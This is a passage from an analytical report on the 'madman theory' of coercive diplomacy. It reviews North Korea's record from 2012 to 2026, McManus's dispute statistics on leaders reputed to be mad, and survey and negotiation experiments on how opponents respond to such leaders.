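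The last attempt at a trade of this kind failed almost at once. On February 29, 2012, the Obama administration offered 240,000 tons of food in exchange for a halt to nuclear and missile tests. Sixteen days later North Korea announced a satellite launch. American officials had reportedly warned that they would consider this a violation, and they suspended the deal when the rocket went up in April. Snyder had noted ten years earlier that North Korean negotiators tend to keep agreements to the letter and read their obligations as narrowly as they can. This approach brings in a little money at first but gives the other side less reason to sign anything else.

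### The attacks of 2010

In March 2010 an explosion sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan* and killed 46 sailors. An international investigation blamed a North Korean torpedo, but North Korea denied responsibility. That November, North Korea shelled the island of Yeonpyeong, killing two marines and two civilians.

These attacks are evidence against the idea that seeming reckless wins concessions. South Korea cut off most trade with the North after the sinking and kept it cut off. Denying an attack also makes it a poor way to demand something, because the victim can't tell what would satisfy the attacker. In December 2010 South Korea announced another artillery exercise on Yeonpyeong, and North Korea threatened to hit back harder than it had in November. The South held the exercise anyway, and the North did nothing, saying it was not worth reacting.

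Pyongyang did escape heavy punishment. Robert Gates, then the American defense secretary, wrote in his memoir that South Korea's original plans for retaliation had seemed disproportionately aggressive, and that he and others spent days persuading Seoul to hold back. American officials were evidently afraid of what might follow, and they had reason enough, since about half of South Korea's people live in or around Seoul, within range of North Korean artillery.

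### Threats in both directions, 2017

The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea*, a chronology from 2016 to 2020, lists scores of missile tests and three nuclear tests in 2016 and 2017. In July 2017, North Korea tested missiles that could probably reach the American mainland. This time the American president, Donald Trump, was also trying to look dangerous. On August 8, he promised "fire and fury like the world has never seen". North Korea said it was planning to fire missiles into the sea near Guam, an American island with a large air base. In September, Trump told the United Nations that he might have to "totally destroy" North Korea, and Kim Jong Un called him mentally deranged.

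Neither man carried out these threats or gave in to the other's. Kim tested his most powerful bomb 26 days after the "fire and fury" remark and his largest missile up to then in late November. He then declared his nuclear force complete and stopped testing, which is roughly when he would have stopped if he were following his own schedule, regardless of what Trump said. Seitz and Talmadge conclude that Trump achieved no more than earlier presidents, while the North's nuclear capabilities advanced considerably.

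In 2017 the Security Council responded to Kim's weapons program by banning North Korean exports of coal, textiles and seafood. China, which bought most of them, enforced the ban much more strictly than it had enforced earlier sanctions. The loss of trade gave Kim a reason to negotiate in 2018 that was unrelated to Trump's temper. Trump's threats may have had more influence on South Korea, whose new president, Moon Jae-in, had campaigned on talking to the North and had good reason to fear a war he couldn't prevent. Moon invited North Korea to the Winter Olympics in February 2018, and within weeks of the Games Trump had accepted an invitation to meet Kim.

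### Singapore and Hanoi

Trump and Kim met in Singapore on June 12, 2018. Kim's father and grandfather had never got a meeting with a sitting American president, and he got one without giving up any warheads. Trump offered security guarantees and Kim reaffirmed his commitment to complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula, according to SAnews' *Kim, Trump agree to complete denuclearization* (2018). The two sides meant different things by "denuclearization." Wertz quotes a North Korean official who explained in 2013 that denuclearization of the peninsula meant totally removing the American nuclear threat to his country.

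Trump also suspended large military exercises with South Korea, as Pyongyang had wanted for decades. In exchange, Kim had paused nuclear and long-range missile tests and blown up the entrances to his test site. These steps were reversible. Kim resumed long-range missile tests in March 2022, and the allies resumed large field exercises that August.

At their second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon if the United States lifted the sanctions that hurt his civilian economy most. Trump thought this was too little, since Kim would have kept his bombs and other nuclear sites, and he left without a deal. A short meeting at the border between the Koreas that June changed nothing. Kim had most wanted relief from the sanctions of 2016 and 2017, and his threats, tests and three meetings with Trump hadn't won it.

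### What Pyongyang has in late 2026

Kim asked for a meeting with Trump in 2018, but by 2026 he could decline one. He now refuses to discuss giving up his weapons and describes North Korea's nuclear status as irreversible. According to Arms Control Today's *Trump, Xi Said Committed to North Korea Denuclearization* (2026), he will not negotiate while Washington insists on denuclearization. Trump hoped to see him during a trip to China in November 2026 but came home without a meeting, which he put down to "too many meetings". *Why the fourth Trump and Kim Jong Un summit keeps not happening* (Cole, 2026) cites the Oxford researcher Edward Howell, who says Kim first wants the United States to accept North Korea as a nuclear state.

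The pressure on Kim to disarm has also weakened. After Xi Jinping held talks with him in Pyongyang in June 2026, there were no reports that Xi had raised denuclearization, according to The Korea Times' *US State Dep't repeats Trump, Xi's shared goal of denuclearizing N. Korea* (2026), although Washington said that Xi and Trump had reaffirmed the goal a few weeks earlier. In November the American, Chinese and Russian leaders issued a joint declaration that promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but did not mention North Korea, according to Euronews' *Trump leaves China without meeting North Korea's Kim Jong-un* (2026). The pressure weakened as Kim kept building weapons and relations among the great powers worsened, not because any government was responding to a threat.

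North Korea has gained more by supplying Russia than it did from decades of threatening the United States. It has sent weapons for the war in Ukraine since 2023 and troops since 2024. In return it has received hard currency and, in June 2024, a mutual defense treaty. That March, Russia had already used its veto to end the United Nations panel that monitored sanctions against North Korea. Lim and Lee (2026), in *All the Way With Moscow?*, think Pyongyang also wants advanced technology and a permanent place in Russia's arms industry. But North Korean troops have suffered heavy losses, which Ukrainian military intelligence puts at 7,058 in the Kursk region, including 2,251 dead (h.ua, *Північна Корея призупинила частину військової підтримки Росії*, 2026). South Korea's estimate was about 6,000 killed and wounded.

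Kim may even be using the partnership as leverage over Russia by holding back weapons and troops. Ukrainian intelligence said in late November 2026 that North Korea had temporarily stopped shipping artillery shells and ballistic missiles because a Russian official had offered to help calm relations between the two Koreas. North Korea was also reportedly delaying a Russian request to raise its force from about 8,500 soldiers to 50,000. Reuters could not verify the claims (AsiaOne, 2026, *Ukraine says North Korea temporarily halted missile shipments to ally Russia*), and the Kremlin declined to comment on the reported friction (Bremer, 2026, *Russia says North Korea relations remain ‘neighborly’ after reports of dispute*). Ukraine has an obvious interest in publicizing a quarrel between its enemies.

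### Reckless or calculating?

Those who credit North Korea's gains to a madman strategy can point to its long history of violence. The political scientist Richard Betts wrote in 1994 that Pyongyang had shown its appetite for risk in "more consistently reckless provocations than any other government". Simon's *Kim Jong-un and the “Madman Theory” of Diplomacy* suggests that the occasional limited attack on South Korea keeps the bluff credible, because opponents eventually stop believing a government that only makes threats.

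In *North Korea and the "Madman" theory* (1994), published during the first nuclear crisis, the political scientist Denny Roy disputed the idea that the regime was irrational. After the second nuclear test, he argued that its provocations were more plausibly meant to deter much stronger enemies and to increase its leverage when it demanded payments. *North Korea's Military-Diplomatic Campaigns, 1966-2008* (Michishita, 2010) traces four decades of such episodes, beginning with border raids in the 1960s, and finds that the regime consistently used force in a calculated way for political ends. Snyder went further and called North Korean negotiating "all-too-predictable". He thought that if anything in the relationship looked crazy, it was the inconsistency of American and South Korean policy.

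These findings don't fully refute the madman theory, which requires only a reputation for madness. Seeming wild could benefit a calculating government, and would make Roy's second purpose easier to achieve. The theory's supporters would need evidence that officials in Washington or Seoul made a concession because they doubted the North Korean leadership's sanity. The concessions of 1994 and 2007 have simpler explanations, and North Korea did not win its concessions in the years when it behaved most alarmingly. This fits Sechser and Fuhrmann's conclusion that its leaders never convinced opponents they were mad.

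Snyder observed that North Korea tolerates a crisis better than the United States does, which is an advantage in brinkmanship. This tolerance probably comes from real preferences. Wertz points out that the famine showed how much suffering the regime would impose on its people to stay in power. A government like that can hold out against sanctions that would bring down another, and its opponents know this without having to wonder about its reasoning.

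North Korea has also gained leverage from its weakness. Snyder writes that its negotiators have used even the prospect of their country's collapse. North Korea can benefit from China's fear of a collapse without threatening anybody. China doesn't want refugees and loose nuclear weapons on its border, and it has generally put stability ahead of disarmament.

A regime that fears collapse might also start a war, and two American political scientists, Victor Cha and David Kang, disagreed about how likely that was. Cha argued in their joint book *Nuclear North Korea* (2003) that a rational leadership could attack even if it expected to lose. If the Kims thought they had a 10% chance of surviving under the status quo and a 20% chance if they used force to disrupt it, attacking would be the better choice even though it would probably fail. Kang replied that scholars had been forecasting a North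 Korean attack for decades. In *International Relations Theory and the Second Korean War* (2003), he reviews those predictions, including the claim that a weakening North would fight as it fell further behind the South, and argues that the war never came because the North was deterred like any other state.

The evidence so far favors Kang, since more than twenty further years have passed without an invasion. But Cha's argument is hard to refute because it concerns a situation that may not have arisen yet. It also explains why aid to a frightening regime can make sense. If the danger is that a government will attack out of despair, one with something to lose is safer, and those it threatens can gain some security by giving it aid. Aid would not work with a leader who might attack at any time for no reason.

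### Survival and payment

North Korea's record is strongest on survival. The Kims have outlasted the Soviet Union and the famine, and the United States has not attacked their territory since 1953. American presidents held back long before North Korea had a nuclear bomb. When North Korea seized the spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968, it held the crew for eleven months and released them only after an American general signed an apology while disowning it. The next year, North Korea shot down an EC-121 spy plane and Nixon did not retaliate. North Korea's artillery, its alliance with China and America's war in Vietnam are enough to explain this restraint. Nuclear weapons have presumably made an attack even less attractive, though nobody can show that any president would otherwise have ordered one.

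The record on concessions is much weaker. North Korea has won fuel, food and meetings, mostly in exchange for limits on its own program, and nearly all of these gains ended within a few years. It has demanded a peace treaty and normal relations with the United States for decades without getting either. Heavy sanctions also constrained it until Russia began helping it evade them, and it is still much poorer than the South.

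A reputation for madness is supposed to help most with compellence, where North Korea has done worst. It has done well at deterring invasion, but it hardly needs the reputation for that, because nobody doubts that a government will defend its own territory.

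## What statistics on disputes between states show

The nearest substitute for rerunning the crises over Berlin or Yongbyon with a calmer leader is to compare many leaders who seemed mad with many who did not. McManus made the first large comparison of this kind in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, which appeared online in December 2019 and in print in January 2021. McManus found that other states started disputes with leaders who had strong reputations for madness far more often than with anyone else. It is much harder to tell whether such leaders did better or worse in the disputes they started themselves.

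### Measuring a reputation from the news

McManus counted how often English-language publications called a leader crazy, insane or irrational each year from 1986 to 2010. Her research assistants searched a news database for these adjectives within five words of "leader", "president" or "prime minister", then read the results to find those that described a country's current leader. Under the rules in her *Online Appendix to "Crazy like a Fox?"*, they skipped denials, remarks about a leader's tone, and anything leaders said about themselves. They included quotations from other people, and counted a quotation again each time another outlet printed it. For example, Saddam Hussein's score rose when the Israeli prime minister, Yitzhak Shamir, called him "this crazy man" in February 1991.

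Raw counts would make American presidents look mad simply because reporters write so much about them. McManus therefore divided each count by the number of articles expected about a typical leader of the same country, given its population, wealth, region and similar factors. Dividing by the actual number would have made the scores of leaders who behave wildly too low, because their behavior attracts extra coverage.

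Most leaders score zero in most years. Of the scores above zero, McManus classed the top 15% as strong reputations and the rest as slight. Saddam, Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe, Kim Jong Il and Mahmoud Ahmadinejad of Iran each had a strong reputation in at least three years. George W. Bush, Tony Blair and the Australian prime minister John Howard each had a slight reputation for eight or nine years. Leaders of democracies were more likely than autocrats to have a slight reputation, perhaps because newspapers print so much of what their critics say.

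Abdalá Bucaram, an Ecuadorian president nicknamed "El Loco", has the highest score. Congress removed him for mental incapacity in 1997 after six months in office. Presumably few of the people who called him crazy feared he would start a war, so newspaper adjectives are only a rough measure of the reputation that matters to the madman theory.

### Leaders whom others challenge

McManus's test of deterrence has 62,384 observations. Each covers one state and one potential challenger in a single year, and the two states are either neighbors or include a major power. She estimated the chance that the challenger would start a militarized dispute, which can be a threat, a show of force, or an attack. She used the target leader's reputation score from the year before, so that the dispute itself could not create the reputation. She also accounted for military strength, distance, democracy, how long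 the states had been at peace, and how many disputes each leader had recently started.

A leader with a strong reputation for madness was nearly six times as likely to face a challenge as a leader with none. The average chance of a challenge from each potential challenger was 0.7% a year in the sample, so a strong reputation meant a chance of roughly 4%. A slight reputation raised the chance by about 40%. McManus calls the effect on general deterrence, the discouragement of challenges before a crisis begins, "purely harmful".

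Once McManus allowed for their recent record, leaders with strong reputations were not clearly more likely than others to start a dispute. This suggests that they weren't challenged just because they started more disputes themselves.

McManus thinks the commitment problem may cause the harm. If so, the harm should be greatest when the leader's state is strong, because a strong state has more opportunity to break its word. But in this test, the harm was greatest when the leader's state was weak compared with its challenger. That looks more like governments acting against alarming leaders when they can do so fairly safely. Iraq and Libya were vulnerable in this way, unlike the Soviet Union.

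### Challenges from leaders who seem mad

To see what happens when a leader with a reputation for madness makes the first move, McManus recorded whether the target in each of 759 disputes responded by threatening, showing or using force. Targets did so in 42% of the disputes. They were about 40% more likely to respond this way to a leader with a strong reputation for madness than to a leader with none, which would mean a response rate of roughly 58%. Slight reputations made no clear difference on average.

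The share of challenges that go unanswered is only indirect evidence about compellence, because a government can stay quiet without conceding. It may be frightened, or it may not think the challenge deserves a reply.

Slight reputations for madness do seem to have helped some leaders in crises. They made targets less likely to respond, but only when the initiator held less than about 40% of the pair's combined military power. McManus's article originally reported that they helped leaders whose states held about half or more of that power, but McManus had miscoded the variable for relative power and published a correction in August 2020 that reversed the finding.

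In the corrected model, the effect of a reputation on the chance of an answer depends on the initiator's share of the power, *s*. It is −1.06 + 1.24*s* for a slight reputation and −0.36 + 1.30*s* for a strong one, where a negative number means that the target is less likely to answer. These numbers are on the model's own scale, so it helps to convert them into percentages. For a target that would have a 42% chance of answering a leader with no reputation, the chances become:

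| Initiator's share of military power | Slight reputation | Strong reputation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 38% |
| 80% | 39% | 68% |

The margins of error are wide, especially for leaders with only a slight reputation for madness, but the pattern is consistent with the commitment problem. A weak state cannot easily follow one demand with a larger one, so its opponent can let a provocation pass without much fear of the next. An opponent of a strong state with an alarming leader has more reason to resist at once.

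The correction also affects how the study applies to Donald Trump. A commentary on Tufts University's website suggested that he had a slight reputation for madness, but expressed doubt that he could play the madman effectively. Under the corrected finding, such a reputation would help him little anyway, because the United States has far more than 40% of the combined power in almost any dispute it enters.

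McManus's corrected results also show that leaders with strong reputations for madness were less likely than others to respond with force when other states challenged them, although people who fear a madman usually expect him to hit back. Many of these leaders faced the United States or its allies, against whom hitting back would have been close to hopeless, so their restraint may have been sensible. The result also weakens or disappears in several of McManus's checks, so it is weak evidence.

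### How well the results survive other choices

Leaders with strong reputations started only 14 or 15 of the 759 disputes, so small changes in method can change the results a lot. The table compares estimates for strong reputations from McManus, after the correction, under different versions of the two tests. Higher estimates are worse for the leader. The figures in parentheses are standard errors, which measure uncertainty. If an estimate is less than about twice its standard error, the true effect could easily be zero.

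| Version | Others challenge the leader | Targets answer the leader's challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 0.90 (0.14) | 0.44 (0.16) |
| Allowing for differences between years | 0.90 (0.14) | 0.57 (0.21) |
| English-speaking Western countries left out | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.49 (0.15) |
| "Strong" means the top 20% of scores | 0.91 (0.12) | 0.25 (0.18) |
| Quotations left out | 1.00 (0.17) | 0.22 (0.25) |
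| Reputation averaged over 5 years | 0.69 (0.15) | 0.07 (0.17) |
| Reputation averaged over 10 years | 0.74 (0.14) | −0.06 (0.17) |

The harm to deterrence is clear in every row. The harm in crises disappears when McManus averages reputations over several years, and becomes too uncertain to rely on when she drops quotations or lowers the threshold for a strong reputation. The crisis result also depends on a few extreme scores. When she uses the scores themselves instead of the categories, the estimate is 0.26, but leaving out the six disputes with the highest scores reduces it to 0.10, with a standard error of 0.12.

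Some checks strengthen the crisis result. When McManus counted only the top 5% or 10% of scores as "strong", the estimate rose to almost 0.7. Perhaps only the most notorious leaders provoke this resistance, but with so few disputes, it is hard to separate the effect of notoriety from the circumstances of each dispute.

The most relevant check for compellence covers the 491 disputes in which a state was trying to change the existing situation. The estimate for these disputes is −0.31, with a standard error of 0.45. The sign has flipped, but the estimate is so uncertain that strong reputations might have helped a good deal, harmed a good deal or made no difference.

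An earlier study by McManus and three students suggested the opposite about how targets respond. *Trump's foreign policy is unlikely to benefit from a "Madman" advantage* (McManus, Gerard and colleagues, 2017) reported that targets answered 43% of challenges from "really mad" leaders and 57% of those from sane ones. It used news from 1986 to 2005 and counted "unpredictable" and "erratic" as well as the three adjectives in the later study. It also averaged reputations over time and put the top 20% of leaders in the "really mad" group.

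Averaging and the 20% cutoff shrink the effect in the later study too, but neither turns it into a large advantage. The additional adjectives may explain some of the difference, because a leader can be erratic without seeming insane. But the same researcher got opposite results from two reasonable ways of measuring a reputation, so the 1.4-fold increase in the final article is weak evidence that madness makes targets fight back.

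The 2017 analysis also found that "really mad" leaders who started disputes were about two-thirds less likely than other leaders to win, meaning that the situation changed in their favor or the other side clearly yielded. They won less often even in the version where targets more often let their provocations pass. McManus and colleagues caution that truly mad leaders may make strategic errors, which would reduce their winnings even if their reputations helped them.

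### A few leaders in an English-language press

Saddam Hussein appears in 12 of the 20 observations that most influence the deterrence result, and the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic appears in another four. Some of these observations overlap. For instance, the American, British, French and Greek leaders each appear as Milosevic's challenger in 1992. They were responding to the same wars in Yugoslavia, so the four observations contain less information than four unrelated disputes would.

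McManus checked whether any single observation was distorting the result and found none that came close to the usual threshold for concern. But that check removes only one observation at a time, so it doesn't test whether Saddam's observations distort the result as a group. The period also matters, because for most of the years from 1986 to 2010 the United States had no equal, and it led coalitions against several of the leaders with the strongest reputations for madness. The same reputations might have had different effects when a rival superpower could protect its clients.

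Relying on newspapers may also bias the results. Western journalists may be quicker to call a leader insane if he opposes their governments, and those governments are also the most able to attack him. McManus left out American sources in one test and, in another, accounted for how often each country voted with the United States at the United Nations. The deterrence result held in both cases. But all her sources were still in English, and they can't show what officials in Tehran or Pyongyang believed about the leaders they faced.

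Governments might also call a leader mad because they are already preparing to fight him, which would reverse cause and effect. Shamir, for example, spoke about Saddam during the Gulf War, when Iraq was firing missiles at Israel. Using the previous year's score reduces this problem in a sudden crisis but not in a long confrontation. The United States and Iraq were in conflict from 1990 to 2003, so one year's insults and the next year's air strikes could come from the same quarrel.

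Two of McManus's checks address this. Dropping quotations, which removes most of the insults from hostile politicians, made the deterrence estimate slightly larger. Restricting the test to pairs of states that had already had a dispute in the previous 15 years reduced the estimate from 0.90 to 0.52, which is still four times its standard error. That drop suggests that existing hostility accounts for some, but probably not all, of the association between seeming mad and facing challenges.

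The sample can't answer the game theorists' question of what happens when both sides pretend to be mad, because none of the 759 disputes was between two leaders with strong reputations for madness. Disputes may be more common between two leaders with slight reputations for it, but McManus's estimate is too uncertain to tell.

### Pacts, sanctions and purges

Reputations for madness may also matter outside crises. From 1986 to 2010, leaders with strong reputations for madness signed more nonaggression pacts, in which states promise not to attack each other, perhaps because neighbors who feared them wanted formal assurances. In a statistical model that controls for rivalry, military power and other differences, the chance that a pair of states would sign a pact in a given year was about 0.23% without such a reputation, 0.29% with a slight one and 1.02% with a strong one. The effect was weaker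 for states that were farther away or had more allies, as one would expect if fear was the motive.

Fear may not be the whole explanation, because leaders with strong reputations were also more likely to sign defense pacts. They may sign more treaties of every kind, perhaps to escape isolation. A nonaggression pact also gives a leader who makes threats only a modest gain, since he has to make the same promise he receives. It can offer the other side little security, too. Saudi Arabia signed one with Saddam in 1989, and a year later he invaded Kuwait, which borders Saudi Arabia.

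In economic sanctions, the leader with the madman reputation is here the one under pressure. Li (2025), in *Understanding the effect of madman leaders on economic sanctions*, examined American, United Nations and European Union sanctions from 1989 to 2012. Li used coarsened exact matching, which groups cases with broadly similar characteristics and makes comparisons within each group. "Madman" leaders were less likely than comparable leaders to back down. Li argues that they want to protect their reputations, which a visible retreat would damage.

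A leader who holds out against sanctions avoids making a concession but doesn't win one, and the sanctions go on hurting his country. The comparison also covers only sanctions that governments imposed, so it would leave out leaders who gave in at the first threat. If governments tend to threaten flexible leaders and impose sanctions on stubborn ones, that could affect the results in ways that matching leaders on their visible characteristics would not fully remove.

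A reputation for madness may also reflect how a leader behaves at home. *Madness as Strategy?* (2026), which covers 110 countries from 1981 to 2005, finds that authoritarian leaders with such reputations were more likely to purge their military elites violently. The association held after the analysis accounted for political institutions, economic conditions and changes of leadership. It was stronger for leaders with military backgrounds, weaker for those who had been in office longer, and mostly short-lived.

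*Madness as Strategy?* interprets the reputation for madness as a strategic signal, but a simpler explanation is that a ruler who kills his generals gets called mad, or that a violent temperament leads to both the killings and the reputation. In McManus's disputes too, if leaders who seem mad really are more violent, other governments may be reacting to what these leaders do. A sane leader who only copied their manner might then not get the same reaction.

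## What experiments show about facing a mad opponent

An experiment can separate the effect of a leader's reputation from the effect of his behavior. Researchers describe the same crisis to all participants, change only what they say about the leader, and compare the answers. Because participants are randomly assigned a version, the leader's army or record of violence can't explain a difference between the groups. But the participants are usually ordinary citizens who risk nothing by being wrong.

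### Believing the threat and doubting the promise

In *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023), the political scientist Joshua Schwartz reports five survey experiments with the American public about leaders who seem mad. They show that perceived madness gives a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries but does the leader substantial harm at home. Schwartz considers this clearer support for the madman theory than most earlier research had found, and he thinks other scholars have underestimated the benefits abroad.

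McManus, who had earlier counted adjectives in newspapers, has also used a survey and survey experiments. She finds that madness makes a leader's threats more credible but his commitments to peace less so, especially if his reputation for madness is very strong. She had found only mixed support for this explanation in her statistics on disputes.

A reputation for madness helps a leader overall only if the added chance that he attacks a target that resists outweighs the added chance that he attacks one that complies. Suppose a sane leader has a 20% chance of attacking a target that resists and never attacks one that complies. He can then demand concessions worth up to 20% of the harm an attack would do to the target. If a reputation for madness raises the chance that he attacks a resisting target to 50%, he can demand more than before only if the chance that he attacks a compliant one stays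 below 37.5%. At 30% he could demand about 29% of the harm, and at 40% only about 17%.

### Fanatics and fools

In his University of Chicago doctoral dissertation, *Fanatics, Fools, and Madmen*, Nicholas Campbell-Seremetis (2020) set out to show that perceived irrationality has the opposite effect to the one Schelling described. He argues that "madness" conflates two faults of judgment. A biased leader is deluded, dogmatic or ruled by his temper, and ignores evidence he dislikes. An incompetent leader is bad at getting what he wants. Campbell-Seremetis calls a biased but competent leader a fanatic, and an incompetent leader who is open to reason a fool. He keeps "madman" for a leader with both faults, which is narrower than the usual meaning.

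In his first survey, 1,119 Americans read about a nuclear crisis with an imaginary country, Mykonara. He recruited them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. Most also read one or two short opinion articles about Mykonara's ruler, Ekon Omari. One article portrayed Omari as a narcissist surrounded by yes-men, and another as a pragmatist whose advisers challenged him. Others described him as either a skilled commander or a military novice who had weakened himself with ill-conceived purges.

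Campbell-Seremetis repeated the survey with a nationally representative sample of 977 people. He then gave 1,524 more online workers the same articles about Kim Jong Un, nine days before Kim met Trump in Singapore. The table compares people who read that the leader was objective with people who read that he was biased. Its figures include people who were indifferent as well as those who favored force.

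| Survey | Prefer force to diplomacy: objective leader | Prefer force to diplomacy: biased leader | Expect force to work better: objective leader | Expect force to work better: biased leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mykonara, online workers | 28% | 42% | 47% | 79% |
| Mykonara, representative sample | 26% | 43% | 55% | 80% |
| North Korea, online workers | 29% | 35% | 53% | 64% |

Reading that a leader was biased made people more willing to fight him. The effect was smaller for Kim, presumably because most people already had an opinion of him. The articles changed whether people thought reasonable arguments could persuade the leader, by almost 3 points out of 7. Dislike doesn't explain the effect, since in the first survey no article moved people's feelings about the adversary by more than about 5 points on a 100-point scale. Similarly, in an earlier experiment by the psychologist Emily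 Pronin and two colleagues, people were more eager to bomb terrorists after reading that the terrorists were irrational.

In the first Mykonara sample, people who read no article were the least inclined to use force, at 21%. Even among those who read that Omari was both objective and competent, the figure was 32%. The group with no article had only 130 people and may have been unusual, so comparing the articles with each other is safer.

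These results should discourage anyone hoping to gain by seeming mad. But Campbell-Seremetis also asked whether the United States should make major concessions if negotiations would otherwise break down. Of the people who read that Kim was a fanatic, 71% preferred concessions, compared with 57% of those who read that he was a madman in the narrow sense. With about 150 people in each group, that gap is roughly two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though a researcher who compares many groups on many questions will find some gaps like this by luck. The gap didn't appear clearly in the Mykonara survey, where only incompetence made a measurable difference. There, 66% of people who read that Omari was incompetent preferred a breakdown to concessions, against 49% of those who read nothing.

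The same description makes people more willing both to fight and to give in, because talking to a leader who won't listen to reason looks pointless, which leaves force and concessions. People then have to consider how bad a war would be, and in both surveys they expected a war with a competent enemy to be more damaging. If the target would lose 100 in a war with a capable fanatic, 50 in a war with a bungler, and 20 by giving in to a demand, the critical risk is 20% for the fanatic and 40% for the bungler. The bungler therefore has to seem twice as likely to attack to win the same concession.

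A leader who wants to benefit from appearing mad therefore needs to seem unreasonable but not inept. This may be hard, because wild speeches and abrupt reversals can suggest either fault.

Campbell-Seremetis looked for the same pattern among officials by studying American decisions in the Korean War. Most American officials saw the Soviets as responsible statesmen and were willing to talk to them and make some concessions for a ceasefire. They considered the Chinese leaders irrational and incompetent. The Americans joined the talks at Kaesong in 1951 only under heavy pressure from allies, and once there they mostly issued threats and ultimatums to the Chinese. This fits the survey results, but the officials could also have treated the two differently because Chinese troops were killing Americans in large numbers at the time, and because a war with Moscow would have been far more destructive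 than the one in Korea.

### What makes a leader look irrational

Campbell-Seremetis also studied where these impressions come from. In June 2019 he showed 2,000 online workers eight pairs of unnamed leaders and asked which leader in each pair had probably been irrational. All the leaders had threatened to attack a neighbor over disputed land. Their ideology, religion, race and manner varied at random, as did their countries' wealth and military strength, among other things. Strength and wealth mattered a great deal, since a threat from a weak country looks reckless. Ideology and personal manner mattered too.

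He then tested those last two more carefully on another 2,500 people. All read that Mykonara's president had moved troops to the border and fired missiles at a base belonging to a stronger neighbor, Trinamar. People were far more likely to think the president irrational if he spoke angrily or eccentrically, or if his politics were far from their own, even though his decisions were the same in every version.

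This evidence suggests that leaders can gain a reputation for madness just by changing their manner. That helps the theory, but it also creates a problem for it, because a change of manner is easy to fake. The people in the survey had only a page of text and no reason to suspect an act, unlike the Western diplomats who dealt with Khrushchev for years.

The effect of ideology poses a different problem, because a leader can't easily choose how foreign his politics look to others. Some leaders will seem irrational to Americans whether they want to or not, while others could rant for years and still seem only passionate to sympathetic foreigners.

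### The price at home

A leader's own citizens also hear his threats, and in Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs*, Schwartz explained why they tend to dislike a madman strategy. Voters value competence, and a leader who might be crazy doesn't look competent. A threat that is credible only from a madman usually hurts his own country too. People also tend to mind a loss more than they value a gain of the same size, so the promise of a better deal later may not persuade them to accept losses now.

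Nixon thought so too. In a private conversation in 1973 he said, "We are never going to have a madman as president, in this office". He explained that the American system throws such people out about every four years. Schwartz considers this a key reason Nixon hid his madman strategy from the public.

Disapproval at home can weaken a leader's threat, because foreign governments follow his domestic troubles. Suppose the target of a threat will give in if it sees more than a 20% risk that the leader will act, and a reputation for madness raises the chance that he wants to act from 10% to 30%. If he keeps his political support and has a 90% chance of being able to act, the risk is 27% and the target gives in. But if the reputation loses him so much support that he has only a 60% chance of being able to act, the risk is 18% and the target does better to resist.

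How much low approval matters depends on the threat. A trade war or a bombing campaign needs public support for months, and protests helped persuade Nixon to drop Duck Hook before it began. A president could order a nuclear strike before the public knew about it, so low approval should matter less there, except in how it affects the president and the officials around him. A dictator who can ignore public opinion would also lose less by seeming mad, though he may worry more about frightening his own generals.

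An experiment supports one step of this argument. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) summarizes the experiment, which surveyed British members of parliament and American and British government employees. Public support made them more willing to endorse the first use of nuclear weapons against a country that had none. It also made them find other countries' nuclear threats more credible. If officials discount threats that lack public backing, a leader whose own people think him unhinged is at a disadvantage when making threats. However, the experiment varied public support for using the weapons, not what the public thought of the leader's sanity. *Coercive Nuclear Threats Under Domestic Dissonance* (Sukin and Seitz, 2026) examines how public opinion can both enable and constrain nuclear coercion.

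Wucherpfennig and colleagues (2026) surveyed a large sample of Germans about sending arms to Ukraine, which Russia had tried to deter with nuclear threats. Many thought the threats were credible, and those who did were much less willing to send modern weapons. The results suggest that nuclear threats can work indirectly, by frightening voters who then limit what their government can do.

The survey also included experimental treatments meant to change how people saw the nuclear threat, but they had remarkably little effect. The evidence linking fear to reluctance therefore comes largely from differences that already existed among Germans. Some may have opposed arms deliveries because they feared a nuclear attack, while others may have had different reasons and found the nuclear threat a convenient argument. The link also does not show that anyone thought Vladimir Putin mad, since a person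 could fear escalation simply because Russia has thousands of warheads and was already at war nearby.

### Mood swings across the table

Laboratory studies of negotiation come closer to real bargaining, because participants have to make offers and respond to them. Marwan Sinaceur, a psychologist at the business school INSEAD, and three colleagues published three experiments on emotional inconsistency in 2013. In one, pairs of people negotiated face to face, and one member of each pair either stayed angry or alternated between anger and happiness. Another used a simulated opponent who sent angry or happy messages, and in the third, people read about a negotiator and imagined dealing with him. One of the experiments used undergraduates, according to *Emotion in Negotiations*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation.

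All three methods gave the same result. Sinaceur told INSEAD Knowledge, the school's magazine, that people who alternated between anger and another emotion were more likely to win concessions than people who stayed angry. The researchers think this is because mood swings make the other side feel less in control of the outcome.

This seems to be only a limited test of the madman theory, because it compared alternating anger and happiness with steady anger, and most leaders are not steadily angry. The happy spells may also have reassured the other side that the anger would stop if they were accommodating. A leader who alternates between threats and charm might benefit in the same way, but he would then be relying on his friendliness as much as his unpredictability.

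Anger alone has mixed effects. In a 2007 study, the psychologists Gerben van Kleef and Stéphane Côté found that negotiators with little power gave way to an angry opponent whether or not the anger seemed appropriate. Powerful negotiators who thought the anger was inappropriate wanted revenge and demanded more. A government that can retaliate is more like the powerful negotiators.

The corrected dispute statistics differ from the laboratory results, since a slight reputation for madness seemed to help leaders only when their states were weaker than their targets. The results may differ because a laboratory exercise ends with the deal, whereas a strong state can come back with a larger demand.

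Feeling out of control may also have different consequences in a nuclear crisis. A student who feels that way can offer a lower price, but a government might put its forces on alert or strike first while it still can. Rice Business' *Unpredictable Negotiating Behavior Predictably Leads To More Concessions* warns that emotional tactics may stop working over longer relationships even in business, and governments usually have to deal with each other for decades. Governments also rarely make important decisions during a meeting, so advisers have time to compare a leader's outburst with his previous ones, which a student meeting a stranger for half an hour cannot do.

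### Why the dispute record looks worse

Experiments remove several obstacles that real leaders have to overcome. According to Seitz and Talmadge, the target has to receive the message, find the threat credible, and believe that complying will bring safety. A survey delivers the message by telling people that the leader is deluded or erratic. Nixon seems to have failed to get his message across with the nuclear alert of 1969. Credibility is also a smaller obstacle in surveys, because real officials hear conflicting accounts of a foreign leader, some from people who think he is acting.

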